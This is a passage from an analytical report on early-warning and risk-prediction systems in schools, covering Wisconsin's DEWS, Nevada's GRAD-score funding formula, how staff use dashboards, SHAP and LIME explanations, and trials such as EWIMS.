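The pupils picked by the individual model were at somewhat higher risk, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter for deciding whom to help. They estimate, with some uncertainty, that a red label from DEWS raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points. If help adds 5 points, any pupil whose chance is below 95% can gain the full amount. Both groups are far below that on average, and no pupil in the second group had an individual prediction above 85%. Helping 4,400 pupils from either group would therefore produce 220 more graduates.

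The argument depends on the assumption that help adds the same number of points for everyone with room to gain. The researchers estimated the effect of a red label separately for groups such as non-white pupils and found no sign that it differed. However, their estimates ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12, so they could have missed large differences.

The result changes if help is assumed to prevent one failure in eight. The individual list would then produce about 214 more graduates and the school list 176, because the individual list contains more pupils who would otherwise fail. The school list could also produce more graduates than the individual list. Its pupils had better attendance and marks, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that they may respond better to help because they are closer to graduating.

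The school-based list also misses pupils who struggle in successful districts, because pupils in the same surroundings all get the same score. About 10% of the test pupils were not on the list even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues argue that these pupils attend better-resourced schools with fewer at-risk classmates, where staff are more likely to have time for them. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much help these pupils got.

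The method works in Wisconsin because the state's districts are so segregated by income and race. Five of its more than 500 high schools have graduation rates of around 70% and account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Over two-thirds of their students are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Raising these schools' graduation rates to the state average of 90% would prevent two-thirds of their dropouts, or nearly 7% of the state's total. That is a large reduction for five schools, but 90% of the state's dropouts attend other schools.

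Choosing schools has practical advantages too. It requires no detailed files on individual children, and a state can do it years before DEWS would have produced a score. It also allows help that can't be directed at individual students, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Perdomo and colleagues think the result may hold in similar states such as Minnesota or Illinois, but they warn against applying it to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City, without further research.

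The proposal suits a state education department better than a counsellor. A department with money for extra staff can use the score to choose among 500 schools, but a counsellor at one of those schools, with 300 new ninth-graders and time for 30, can't use it to decide whom to help because all 300 have the same score.

### More places or better predictions

A state with a limited budget could spend it on better predictions, on more places or on more effective help. Perdomo compares these options mathematically in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) and works out conditions under which widening access does more good than improving predictions.

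The Wisconsin figures allow a rough comparison of the individual and school lists, with 110 places for 1,000 pupils. If help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for every pupil with room to gain, either list produces 5.5 more graduates. The more accurate model then adds nothing, while every 20 extra places add one graduate. If help instead prevents a fixed share of failures, the more accurate model does better, because the individual list contains about 43 pupils who would not graduate and the school list about 35. The state would need at least 134 places to reach 43 such pupils with the school list, so it can compare the cost of the individual data with the cost of 24 extra places or a few more.

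Funding extra places won't always be better than paying for a more accurate system. DEWS used data that Wisconsin's districts already had to report, so its additional accuracy cost the state little, whereas 24 places with a counsellor or tutor cost money every year. The case for funding places is strongest when a system requires new data collection or an expensive contract.

Some programmes aim to find the people in greatest need, even if helping others would do more good overall. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo study these programmes in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), using data on long-term unemployment in Germany. They find that better prediction tends to help most when a system can predict almost nothing or is already close to perfect. Most early-warning systems probably fall between these extremes, where a programme with few places usually gains more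 by adding places than by improving prediction, since even a perfect ranking can't help more students than there are places.

Individual risk scores help more when the pupils who will fail are spread evenly across schools. Suppose two schools have 100 pupils each, 44 of the 200 will fail to graduate, and a support programme has 50 places. If 40 of the 44 attend one school, giving all the places to randomly chosen pupils there will reach about 20 of them. If each school has 22, the same method will reach only about 11. An individual model that finds 25 in either case would therefore reach about 5 more than the school method in the first case and 14 more in the second.

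Shirali, Abebe and Hardt reach a general version of this conclusion in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (2024). Abebe and Hardt also worked on the Wisconsin paper. In the 2024 paper's model, predictions about individuals work better than school, hospital or neighbourhood averages only when inequality between those units is low and the budget is large. The budget matters because a state with few places can fill them all in its worst schools, while one with many must also look for struggling pupils in ordinary schools.

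### Nevada's funding formula

Nevada went further than Wisconsin by using individual scores to distribute school funding. In 2019 it replaced its 1967 formula with one that pays schools a base amount for each pupil and a supplement, called a weight, for English learners, gifted pupils and at-risk pupils. "At-risk" at first meant eligible for free or reduced-price lunches. More than 240,000 pupils met that definition, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist* (2024).

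A 2023 Nevada law narrowed the at-risk category in the state's funding formula to the fifth of pupils most in need of help to graduate, and left the State Board of Education to choose the measure. The state used the GRAD score, a machine-learning prediction from Infinite Campus, the company whose software holds the state's school records. The score runs from 50 to 150 and draws on 70 to 75 facts about each pupil's marks, attendance, behaviour, home and finances. A high score means the pupil is likely to graduate. In 2024 pupils with scores of 72 or lower counted as at-risk. Tanner and colleagues call Nevada the first state to use machine learning this way in its funding formula.

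The number of pupils for whom Nevada schools received at-risk funding fell to about 63,000. The score flagged more pupils, but the state pays only one supplement per pupil. About a fifth of the flagged pupils were English learners and a fifth were in special education, probably with some overlap. Their schools received the supplements for those groups instead.

The supplement for each remaining pupil rose from about $300 to almost $3,000. Multiplying these figures by the number of pupils gives roughly $70 million before the change and $190 million after, so Nevada was apparently spending more in total on about a quarter as many at-risk pupils. A school with many poor pupils just above the cut-off could still lose funding.

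Educate Nevada Now (2024), a group that campaigns for public-school funding, objected to how the state had chosen the cut-off. In January 2024 testimony, it argued that the formula "essentially worked backwards" from the number of pupils the education department wanted to serve. Programmes with limited places normally set cut-offs this way. The group's stronger objection was that defining "at-risk" to match the budget let the state say that it was fully funding all at-risk pupils. A tutoring programme can be limited to 50 places without its organisers claiming to help every student at risk. In the 2023–24 state tests, 41% of Nevada's pupils scored at the lowest level in mathematics, about twice the share that the law allows the at-risk category to include.

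### Which pupils the score flagged

The share of pupils flagged differed widely between groups, according to the WestEd report.

| Group | Flagged as at-risk, 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| Black | 46% |
| Hispanic | 23% |
| White | 9% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Boys | 24% |
| Girls | 17% |
| In foster care | 54% |
| All pupils | 20% |

These gaps alone don't show whether the score is biased. Tanner and colleagues did not check the score against later graduation, and they state that their case for its precision assumes it predicts graduation accurately. Here a flag also brings money to the pupil's school, so flagging too few Black pupils would cost their schools funding.

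The report does show that the score is narrower than the measure it replaced. Of the at-risk pupils, 96% qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, but so did 82% of all pupils in the state, so lunch eligibility is almost useless for singling anyone out. The state's Commission on School Funding (2024), which advises on the formula, called lunch eligibility "overly broad". Direct certification, a stricter measure of poverty, covers children who qualify for the lunches automatically because their families receive certain public assistance. It applied to 74% of at-risk pupils and 42% of all pupils.

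Flagged pupils also did much worse in tests about seven months later. In mathematics, 70% scored at the lowest level, compared with 32% of other pupils. Some of this gap is expected because the score uses academic performance. The score flagged only 38% of the pupils at the lowest level in mathematics, and schools received no at-risk money for the other 62%.

### Half the list changes in a year

The number of funded pupils fell slightly between 2022–23 and 2023–24, from 63,047 to 60,793, but which pupils were funded changed a great deal. Tanner and colleagues compared this turnover with what would have happened if Nevada had used direct certification.

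| Share of the first year's eligible pupils | GRAD score | Direct certification |
|---|---|---|
| No longer met the measure | 27% | 12% |
| Left Nevada's public schools | 17% | 14% |
| Moved to another funding category | 3% | 3% |
| All who left the list | 47% | 28% |
| Newcomers, as a share of the first year's number | 43% | 24% |
| Net change | −3.6% | −4.0% |

Among pupils who stayed in the public schools and in the same funding category, a third lost their at-risk status because of the score. Some had probably improved. Others may have been so close to the cut-off that a few absences or one bad mark could move them across it. The cut-off is also relative, so a pupil can leave the lowest fifth without improving if others do worse. Two years of data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

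Turnover matters because Nevada bases each year's funding on the count from the previous October, so that schools can plan their budgets. By the following October, nearly half the pupils counted for a school's at-risk funding are no longer on the list. A school that wants to spend the money on individual at-risk pupils has to identify many of them anew each year.

Swings in the total are the bigger problem for districts. Clark County, which had 53,670 of the state's funded at-risk pupils, lost only 49. Washoe County, which includes Reno, lost 1,833 of its 5,057, or 36%, a loss worth about $6 million at the 2025 rate of $3,294 a pupil. With direct certification, Washoe's count would have fallen by 7%. Some of the largest percentage changes were in small districts. Douglas's count fell 43% from 171, and Lincoln's rose 63% from 43. Counts based on direct certification would have been steadier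 in eight of the eleven districts the researchers could compare.

### Precision or stability

According to Tanner and colleagues, a narrower category directs more money to each pupil in greatest need but makes funding less stable, particularly in small districts. Direct certification, a broader category, would have covered about 150,000 pupils in their data, excluding English learners and pupils in special education. Dividing the money for 63,000 pupils among that many would reduce the supplement from $3,294 to about $1,400 per pupil.

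They favour precision in principle, arguing that a measure tied to graduation will target graduation better than a single demographic category. The value of precision depends on how schools spend the money. If a school pays for tutoring for named pupils, the accuracy of the list matters because it determines who gets help. If the school hires a counsellor for everyone, the list affects only how much money the school gets, so stability matters more.

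Nevada could avoid scoring individual pupils by funding its weakest schools, as Perdomo and colleagues suggest for Wisconsin, but it would miss many of the pupils it now funds. One-star schools teach 23% of the state's pupils and 39% of those classed as at-risk, while the other 61% of at-risk pupils attend schools with better ratings or none. Star ratings are a cruder guide than the Wisconsin model, so these figures probably understate how well Nevada could target funding using school data.

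The Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025) records a long debate about the WestEd report that November. Members asked for ways to smooth yearly swings in funding, data over more years, and a transparent index with fewer variables that could match the score's accuracy. A simpler index would address school leaders' complaint that they can't see how much each factor counts. Some principals told researchers at the Guinn Center, a Nevada policy group, that they didn't know what the factors were and so might not be recording the right data. Schools with gaps in their records can lose money when a score determines funding.

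The minutes also record legal and ethical concerns about including gender in the company's formula. It is unclear whether the formula includes gender, since Baker and colleagues listed Infinite Campus among the vendors that keep demographic variables out of their predictions.

### The critics' alternative and the State Board

Educate Nevada Now wants the state to use direct certification, a poverty measure. In *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* (2026), it accepts that the score identifies pupils in need but argues that the formula punishes success, because pupils who improve lose the money that may have helped them. It describes a homeless pupil who did not qualify after a principal had worked hard to keep them on track. Here, past help hides a pupil's risk and so also takes away funding. Direct certification avoids this problem because good marks don't change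 a family's income.

The group writes that the GRAD score led to "nearly a 30% swing in resources", compared with about 10% for direct certification, but those percentages refer to pupils whose status changed. The statewide totals moved by about 4% under both measures. The group reports that Clark County's district lost $36 million in at-risk funding in the past school year. The WestEd data end too early to test this, and Clark's count hardly moved in the two years they cover. The group expects direct certification to cover 90,000 to 100,000 pupils, far fewer than WestEd's 150,000, and concedes that the state might not be able to fund them all fully at once.

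Most other states define at-risk pupils mainly by family poverty, according to the December minutes of the Commission on School Funding (2025). Nevada's education department has modelled alternatives to its GRAD score for the State Board. In October 2025 its deputy superintendent told the Commission that the measures under review identified fewer pupils than the GRAD score. These measures included direct certification, homelessness, foster care and low test results, and they identified fewer pupils partly because some versions counted only poor pupils who also had low test results.

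The Nevada State Board of Education set up a subcommittee in 2025 to find a better definition. According to its June agenda, the subcommittee aimed to have one in time for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in July 2026. In August it heard about four possible models and took no formal action, according to the Nevada State Board of Education's *Summary Minutes of the Board Meeting* (2025). In October, members were still debating whether the law meant the lowest fifth of all pupils or of test scores. A state lawyer advised that the law gave them discretion over the criteria, and the minutes show that they asked for two more analyses instead of adopting a definition. In November the full Board approved the minutes of both meetings without deciding on a definition.

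The Board can choose a different measure, but only the legislature can remove the one-fifth limit. In March 2024, the Commission on School Funding voted to recommend removing the limit and letting the Board decide every two years how many pupils qualify. More than two years later, the Commission's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) still listed that change as one of four possible subjects for the single bill the Commission may propose. The GRAD score was still in use in May 2026, and the Commission's meeting materials in July again covered the stability of at-risk funding.

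## What teachers and advisers do with dashboards and alerts

In Nevada, a flag brings a school money even if nobody there looks at it, but in most early-warning systems it has no effect until a member of staff acts on it. For example, if a ninth-grader is rated red on a Wisconsin high school's September list, a counsellor has to open the list, notice the name, and trust the rating enough to look into it. She then has to find out what is wrong, choose something the school can offer, and find the time to arrange it.

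A failure at any of these five steps leaves the pupil without help. If each step went right four times out of five, independently of the others, only about a third of flags would lead to help (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A more accurate model would mainly make the rating easier for staff to believe, and only if they could tell it was more accurate.

Staff may also look at a warning and decide to do nothing, so a log-in followed by no action is not necessarily a sign of neglect. For *Teaching with Analytics*, Wise and Jung (2019) interviewed five university instructors about a dashboard for their courses. The instructors often started with general curiosity rather than a particular question. They looked for patterns, then used what they knew about the course to explain them. Some changed their teaching or approached particular students, while others chose to wait and see.

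A teacher who sees on a dashboard that a pupil is stuck can walk over and help, but a counsellor has no such obvious response to a forecast of graduation four years away. Molenaar and Knoop-van Campen (2019), in *How Teachers Make Dashboard Information Actionable*, observed 38 primary-school mathematics lessons in which pupils practised on tablets and the teacher's dashboard showed their progress live. The teachers looked at the dashboard about eight times a lesson on average and interpreted it using what they already knew about their pupils.

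### The hours behind a list

Perdomo and colleagues report how many Wisconsin pupils DEWS rated red and yellow, and how many in each group graduated on time. For a counsellor responsible for 300 pupils, those rates give the following workload, assuming it takes half an hour per flagged pupil to read the file, talk to the pupil and call home.

| | Red | Yellow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils flagged | 33 | 18 | 51 |
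| Of these, would not graduate on time | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Hours at 30 minutes each | 16.5 | 9 | 25.5 |

First conversations with all 51 pupils would take the counsellor more than 25 hours, or about two hours for every pupil among them who would not otherwise graduate on time. Checking on all 51 for ten minutes a week would add eight and a half hours a week. The counsellor would spend none of this time on the seven or eight other pupils who would fail to graduate on time although DEWS had rated them green.

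Skipping the yellow pupils saves nine hours but misses three of the 13. That may be reasonable for a counsellor who also has to fix timetables and read college applications. DEWS produced a list only twice a year, so the work came in bursts. A system that updates every week spreads the work out but gives staff more chances to fall behind.

### What Wisconsin's log-ins record

Perdomo and colleagues examined the Wisconsin education department's records of visits to the website where districts saw their DEWS scores. They found that around two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year from 2018 to 2021, with a drop in 2020 at the start of the pandemic.

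Log-in records can understate use, because a district that logged in only once a year could download all its pupils' scores in that visit and use them for months. The records can also overstate use, because each set of log-in details identified a district rather than a school. A large district could count as a user because one administrator had logged in, even if no counsellor ever saw a pupil's name. The records cover only the first of the five steps.

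Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the districts with the greatest need used the system most, but the correlations behind that conclusion are weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, the share of years in which a district logged in had a correlation of −0.16 with its graduation rate, 0.08 with its share of Black residents and −0.01 with its median household income. The strongest correlation was with population, at 0.20. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that teachers in small rural districts know their pupils personally and have less use for such a tool.

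The department's guide recommended immediate action on pupils flagged red, but the state did not require any response, and the response could differ from school to school. Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, cite an unpublished study of how middle-school principals used DEWS, which Knowles had designed. The study found that the link between DEWS and actual help for pupils was weaker than it could have been. Clune and Knowles argue that the state gave schools clear, authoritative information but could attach little money, reward or penalty to it. They write that such a policy often has "just enough power to reach the threshold of the school", by which they mean an administrator's desk.

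DEWS flagged some pupils who were not on the schools' own lists and did not flag others who were. Clune and Knowles report that many schools knew about the mismatch and paid attention to it. It could be useful, because a name on only one list is a reason to look again, but the counsellor then has to decide which list to trust.

That decision is hard for someone who doesn't know how the model works. Principals, superintendents and other staff told The Markup that they had received little training on how DEWS produced its predictions. The department had held training sessions around the state, and its companion guide, Wisconsin DPI (2015), called for continuing training with coaching and practice. Both accounts can be true if most of the people who read the lists never attended the sessions.

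Clune and Knowles proposed a new dashboard in which schools could add or remove names and record the help each pupil received. They said the department had not committed to building it. Without such records, nobody could tell whether a Wisconsin pupil labelled red then received a phone call or a tutor. When the department withdrew DEWS in 2023, it told districts by letter to keep using local data to guide dropout prevention.

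### Open University tutors

The evidence from the Open University is more detailed because it includes both log-in records and interviews. Part-time tutors, who usually work from home, mark students' assignments and answer their questions. The university's system, OU Analyse, predicts each week whether a student will hand in the next assignment. Tutors see the prediction as a red, amber or green light beside the student's marks and a graph of weekly clicks on the course website.

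*Are We Living in LA (P)LA Land?* (Olney, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports how many tutors looked at the data at least once in each academic year.

| Year | Tutors with access | Tutors who used it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58 | 52 | 90% |
| 2016–17 | 706 | 234 | 33% |
| 2017–18 | 300 | 171 | 57% |
| 2018–19 | 3,491 | 1,159 | 33% |

Use was highest when the fewest tutors had access, perhaps because the first to get it were the keenest. In these figures, a tutor who looked once counts the same as one who looked every week. *Empowering online teachers through predictive learning analytics* (Herodotou, Hlosta and colleagues, 2019), a study of 559 teachers, used a finer measure, in which "average" use meant returning to the system throughout a course.

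Olney and colleagues also counted weekly visits on ten science and technology courses in 2017–18. They found 765 visits in the first 11 weeks, 384 in the next 12 and 205 after that, and concluded that use roughly halved every 11 weeks. That overstates the later decline, because two of the courses had ended by the last period, which was also shorter than the others. On the eight longer courses, visits fell from about 58 a week to 26 and then to 23, assuming the courses ran for the university's usual 32 weeks. A smaller group of tutors kept looking after the first 11 weeks.

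Two tutors who had been briefed on the project interviewed 30 colleagues from six of the courses. All 30 had volunteered. Their accounts fit the logs, as 15 of them said that they had used the dashboard most at the start, when they wanted to get to know their students. The interviews add what tutors made of the predictions:

- 25 of the 30 criticised them, often for being wrong about students in both directions. Five were more positive.
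- 21 had opened the dashboard to confirm or settle a worry they already had, mostly by checking a student's clicks and not the prediction.
- Seven said that a red or amber light had led them to act, or would do so if they knew nothing to contradict it.
- One could describe a particular student whose problem the system had brought to light and who, in the tutor's opinion, stayed on the course as a result.
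- 19 thought the dashboard had made some limited contribution to how they supported students, and 11 thought it had made none.

Olney and colleagues argue that volunteers probably liked the tool more than other tutors did, so real use was even lower than the interviews suggest. That's plausible, but tutors with a grievance had a reason to volunteer too. The interviews are good evidence that tutors distrusted the predictions, but the complaints about accuracy are impressions and only weakly support the claim that the predictions were bad. A tutor remembers the student with a red light who handed in excellent work, and few tutors would have kept a tally of the correct predictions.

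Earlier research by Walker and colleagues, which Olney and colleagues summarise, found that tutors already kept their own lists in spreadsheets or on paper. These combined the date of a student's last log-in, missing assignments, disability records and notes of conversations. Tutors usually attributed a student's trouble to health, time management or poor preparation. These causes call for different responses, and an amber light does not indicate which one is needed. In the later interviews, 26 of the 30 tutors said they still relied on other sources of information.

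### The staff or the tool

Researchers disagree about why tutors used the system so little. Earlier interview studies at the Open University, led by Herodotou, found that tutors called the dashboard useful and easy to use but rarely opened it. The reasons given were contracts that did not require its use, resistance to predictions, lack of time for training and little strong evidence that it helped students. On this view, the university should train tutors and make using the system part of the job. *Making Sense of Learning Analytics Dashboards* (Rienties, Herodotou and colleagues, 2018) gives some support for training. It reports on workshops for 95 of the university's teachers, who liked the hands-on approach but doubted that the tools were easy to use. Most wanted more training and support.

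Olney and colleagues object that these studies used methods based on the assumption that the technology is valuable, so low use could only be explained as a fault in the user. They think the dashboard may have been solving a problem tutors didn't have. The ten courses had around 7,500 students and 375 tutors, or about 20 students per tutor on each course. A tutor who marks all the work of 20 students will usually notice a missing assignment without a dashboard warning.

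The university drew the opposite conclusion. It used another paper from the same research programme, *A large-scale implementation of Predictive Learning Analytics in Higher Education*, to support a policy of recommending predictions on all undergraduate courses. That paper found that students of tutors who used the system more had better results, though attentive tutors may both use the system more and help their students more in other ways.

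Olney and colleagues have the better explanation for small groups. It fits the timing of visits, which were most common before tutors knew their students, and it fits Wisconsin, where larger districts logged in more. It applies less well to a counsellor with 300 new ninth-graders. According to Perdomo and colleagues, counsellors in Wisconsin used DEWS mainly to sort pupils arriving in high school, none of whom they had taught. Predictions seem to be most useful to staff who don't yet know the students, but at university a model also has the least information about students when they are new.

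### How much of the overload is measured

Writers on early-warning systems often warn of "alert fatigue", a medical term for what happens when staff see so many alarms that they stop responding. Liu and colleagues cite a hospital study of a widely used system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. These figures measure the number and quality of the alerts, so the claim that doctors and nurses would stop responding to them is an inference.

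The evidence from education has a similar gap, because none of these studies measured overload directly. The figure of 25 hours shows that a list can be too long for the time available, but it is a calculation. The adviser McConvey and colleagues describe, who spends a month working through 40 flagged students, is an invented example. The Open University did measure a decline in visits, but tutors attributed it more often to poor predictions and better alternatives than to workload, which only a few raised as a reservation. A college could measure overload by randomly assigning some advisers 20 names and others 50, then recording how many students each adviser contacted and how soon.

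Staff can also ignore a system that gives them little to read. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot study in which researchers randomly chose which employment caseworkers would see a tool's recommendations. The tool suggested the training or job programme that would help each unemployed person most, which is more useful than a risk score. The caseworkers largely ignored it, and a shorter list would probably not have changed that.

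The number of separate systems may matter as well as the number of names. A report on a pilot at the Open University described the university as "awash" with analytics, predictive models and management dashboards. One course in that pilot emailed tutors a spreadsheet of updated predictions instead of using the dashboard. Tutors then didn't have to log in, but the predictions could still only help if they read the email.

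### Warnings that staff cannot act on

A warning is actionable if it gives staff something they can do and enough time to do it. Many warnings are not actionable because they are based on things staff cannot change, such as a student's age, postcode or parents' education, and a conversation that starts from these is likely to be awkward and short.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction tried to avoid this by giving separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, moves and test results, which it called "malleable" areas. Attendance and behaviour are malleable, but a counsellor can rarely stop a family from moving. After a move, the most useful response may be to introduce the pupil to classmates and check for missed material.

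The DEWS ratings were also out of date, because they described the previous school year. A pupil who had missed 25 days with a broken leg would start September rated as high-risk for attendance even if the leg had healed, and there would be no warning about a pupil whose parents had separated over the summer. The Open University's predictions are much more timely because they concern the next assignment, so a tutor can ring the student before the deadline.

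A red rating for mathematics is also of little use to a school without a mathematics tutor. Wisconsin's 2015 guide gave staff a starting point with a table that linked signals in the data to possible causes and remedies, but the table did not show whether their own school had places available.

Clune and Knowles describe a simpler kind of warning in Dallas, where the school district sent high-school counsellors monthly reports on applications for college and financial aid, and judged the counsellors partly on those reports. A missing application needs no explanation and has an obvious remedy. But it is a much smaller problem than dropping out, and the warnings that are easiest to act on may often concern smaller problems.

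### Explanation tools and their limits

Developers have tried to make predictions more useful by adding reasons. Among the most popular tools is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs that went into it. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for sharing out the winnings of a team. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much the prediction changes when each arrives, and averages over every possible order. For a model with n inputs, the credit for input i is

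φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when it knows only those inputs.

Suppose a model uses only absences and mathematics marks, and the average risk of failing is 10%. For one pupil, the estimated risk is 25% based on absences alone, 20% based on marks alone, and 45% based on both. Absences add 15 points if they are considered first and 25 if they are considered second, so their credit is the average, 20 points. Marks add 10 or 20, for a credit of 15. The average risk plus the two credits equals the pupil's score (10 + 20 + 15 = 45). A dashboard could then list absences as the main reason for the score.

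Other tools explain predictions differently. LIME generates artificial students similar to the real one, records how the model scores them, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another group of tools looks for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. These methods can give conflicting explanations for the same student even when all of them work properly. If risk rises steeply up to 15 absences and then levels off, SHAP may attribute much of a student's risk to their 30 absences, while LIME may attribute very little to them because similar students with 27 or 33 absences have almost the same score.

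In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues (2022) applied five explanation tools, including LIME and two versions of SHAP, to the same models and students. The models predicted success in five large online courses. Different families of tools identified different inputs as important, and the choice of tool affected the explanation more than the choice of course did. An adviser who saw "low quiz activity" as the reason for a flag might have seen "irregular hours" if the developer had picked another tool, and would have had no way of knowing that.

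Even if the tools agreed, they would describe the model, not the student. An input can predict failure without causing it. Open University students work from printed books as well as the website, so a drop in clicks may mean that a student has stopped studying or that she is using the books. One tutor told Olney and colleagues that long periods offline made him wonder whether the student was studying regularly, which is the right way to use such a reason. Telling the student to log in more often would raise her clicks, and perhaps change her dashboard light to green, without teaching her anything.

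Explanations can still help staff catch mistakes. If the model flags a pupil mainly because of 25 absences, and the counsellor knows the pupil was out with a broken leg, she can dismiss the flag in a few seconds. For this purpose, the explanation only has to describe accurately what the model did, which is a lower standard than explaining why the pupil is struggling.

### Named owners and suggested next steps

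The best-known attempt to join flags to help is the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), for which the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a non-profit research organisation, publishes guidance. AIR's *High School EWIMS Implementation Guide* (2024) describes a repeating cycle in which a school identifies pupils who are off track, matches them with suitable help and monitors their progress. Clune and Knowles set out its seven steps:

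1. Form a team with assigned roles, regular meetings and the authority to use the school's resources.
2. Set up the data tool.
3. Review the data for individual pupils and for patterns across the school.
4. Work out what lies behind the flags, with information from teachers and parents.
5. List the help the school has, assign pupils to it and note what is missing.
6. Check whether the pupils are improving and whether the help works.
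7. Revise the process, including the cut-offs, for the next year.

Only steps 2 and 3 concern the data. The others cover the points where follow-up on Wisconsin's flags tended to fail, especially choosing a response and checking whether it worked. They also take time, which Clune and Knowles call the most critical resource. A team discussing 51 pupils in an hour would have about 70 seconds for each. With ten pupils, it would have six minutes for each, enough to agree who will call the family and when. In a trial of EWIMS that found some benefits, schools only partly implemented the process in the first year, according to AIR's *Getting Students on Track for Graduation*.

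The school district in Prince George's County, Maryland, set a single goal of getting more ninth-graders promoted to tenth grade, and made named people answerable for the results. Four times a year, principals received a report comparing each pupil's original chance of promotion with the latest one, so that staff could see who was improving. School teams read the full file of every at-risk pupil and chose suitable help, while district supervisors checked what the principals were doing. Clune and Knowles report that the promotion rate rose by 4.2 percentage points in a year, to 79.7%. There was no comparison group, and because each high school had a target of five points, some of the rise could have come from more lenient promotion. Even so, the district did much more to get staff to respond than put a list on a website.

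The quarterly updates filled a gap that DEWS had left. A counsellor can't use a score based on last year's data to judge in January whether the tutoring that began in October is working. Clune and Knowles recommended that Wisconsin add measures of short-term change, arguing that teachers can often tell who is at risk but find it harder to judge progress.

### Language models that summarise and draft

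Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can make dashboards and explanations easier to use. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2025) used a series of prompts to turn the output of explanation tools into written advice for students in online courses. They generated 21,915 explanations with three language models and asked 114 university students to compare examples with the tools' usual output. The students preferred the written version about 90% of the time. This is weak evidence that the advice is good, because the alternative was a technical display and a readable explanation can still be wrong.

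*The effects of generative AI agents and scaffolding on enhancing students' comprehension of visual learning analytics* (Yan, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring understanding, through a controlled experiment in which 117 university students interpreted charts. Students whose chatbot answered their questions improved about as much as students who worked through guiding questions without a chatbot. Students whose chatbot asked the guiding questions did better than both groups, and they kept their advantage after the researchers removed the chatbot. If the result carries over to staff, a tool that asks an adviser what she knows about a student's absences may be more useful than one that gives her a summary.

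Both experiments involved students, who each have only their own record to consider and good reason to care about it. An adviser has dozens of records and may be tempted to send whatever the model drafts. Any weakness in the explanation behind the draft will carry over into it. Given the SHAP credits in the earlier example, a language model could easily write that a pupil is likely to fail because of her absences, when the tool has shown only that the absences raised her score. A bar chart leaves that causal claim vague, but an email to her parents would state it as a fact about their daughter.

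Drafting also addresses only a small part of the workload. If it saved five minutes on each of the counsellor's 51 pupils, she would get back just over four of her 25 hours. She would still need the rest to talk to the pupils and find them help.

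## Whether warnings improve results in schools

Schools that adopt an early-warning system often report better results a year or two later. *Student success systems show dramatic impact on course failure, chronic absenteeism rates*, in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, gives figures from the GRAD Partnership, a programme based at Johns Hopkins University that helps schools combine early-warning data with staff teams. In schools that began in 2022–23 and continued the next year, chronic absence fell from 29% to 21% and the course-failure rate from 31% to 20%.

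The figures can't show how much of the fall in chronic absence at these schools came from the system. Chronic absence was falling nationally anyway, after peaking at 28% in 2022. These schools went from above the national average to below the estimated national rate, so they seem to have improved faster than most. But they had chosen to join, and their leaders may already have been determined to reduce absence. The figures also exclude schools that gave up after a year.

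Flagged students also tend to improve without help. Suppose a school flags 100 students who each missed four days in September. Half have a lasting problem and will miss four days every month, while the other half had flu and normally miss one. In October the group will average 2.5 days, a fall of 38%, even if the school does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any group selected for recent bad results.

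### Lotteries and cut-offs

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance which schools get the programme. With enough schools, the two groups will be similar in poverty, leadership, flu outbreaks and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any later difference comes either from the programme or from chance, and a statistical test shows how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

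Researchers usually randomise schools instead of students, because a teacher who has learned to watch for absences can't ignore them in half the class. This makes the results less precise, because students in the same school share teachers, rules and bus routes. A trial with 37,000 students in 73 schools therefore gives much less information than 37,000 independent observations would.

A regression discontinuity design can estimate the effect of a warning without random assignment. If a system flags everyone who scores below 75.5, a student at 75.4 and a student at 75.6 are nearly alike except for the flag. If students just below the cut-off do better than those just above it, the likely cause is the flag and whatever staff did about it. The method fails if someone can move scores across the cut-off, or if another programme uses the same one. Even when the method works, its results apply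 only to students near the cut-off.

### EWIMS in 73 high schools

A large American trial tested the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), the seven-step process in which a school team reviews flags, chooses help and checks on progress. AIR randomly assigned 37 of 73 high schools in three Midwestern states to start EWIMS in 2014–15, and the other 36 to carry on as usual and wait a year before starting. Together, the schools had 37,671 first- and second-year students.

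According to THE Journal's *Study*, the tool flagged students who were chronically absent, failed a course, had a grade average below 2.0 (a C), received a suspension or fell behind on credits. The trial measured mostly the same indicators after one year.

| Outcome | EWIMS schools | Control schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronically absent | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
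| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to be on track | 14% | 14% | No |

In a school with 500 students in these two years, the first two differences amount to about 20 fewer chronically absent students and 25 fewer who fail a course. THE Journal also lists a higher average grade among the benefits, 2.98 against 2.87, but this result deserves less weight because it came from a secondary check, not the trial's main measure of grades. It is more worrying that the share of students short of credits did not change, because students need credits to graduate. Perhaps the programme mainly helped students who would have failed one course, not those failing several.

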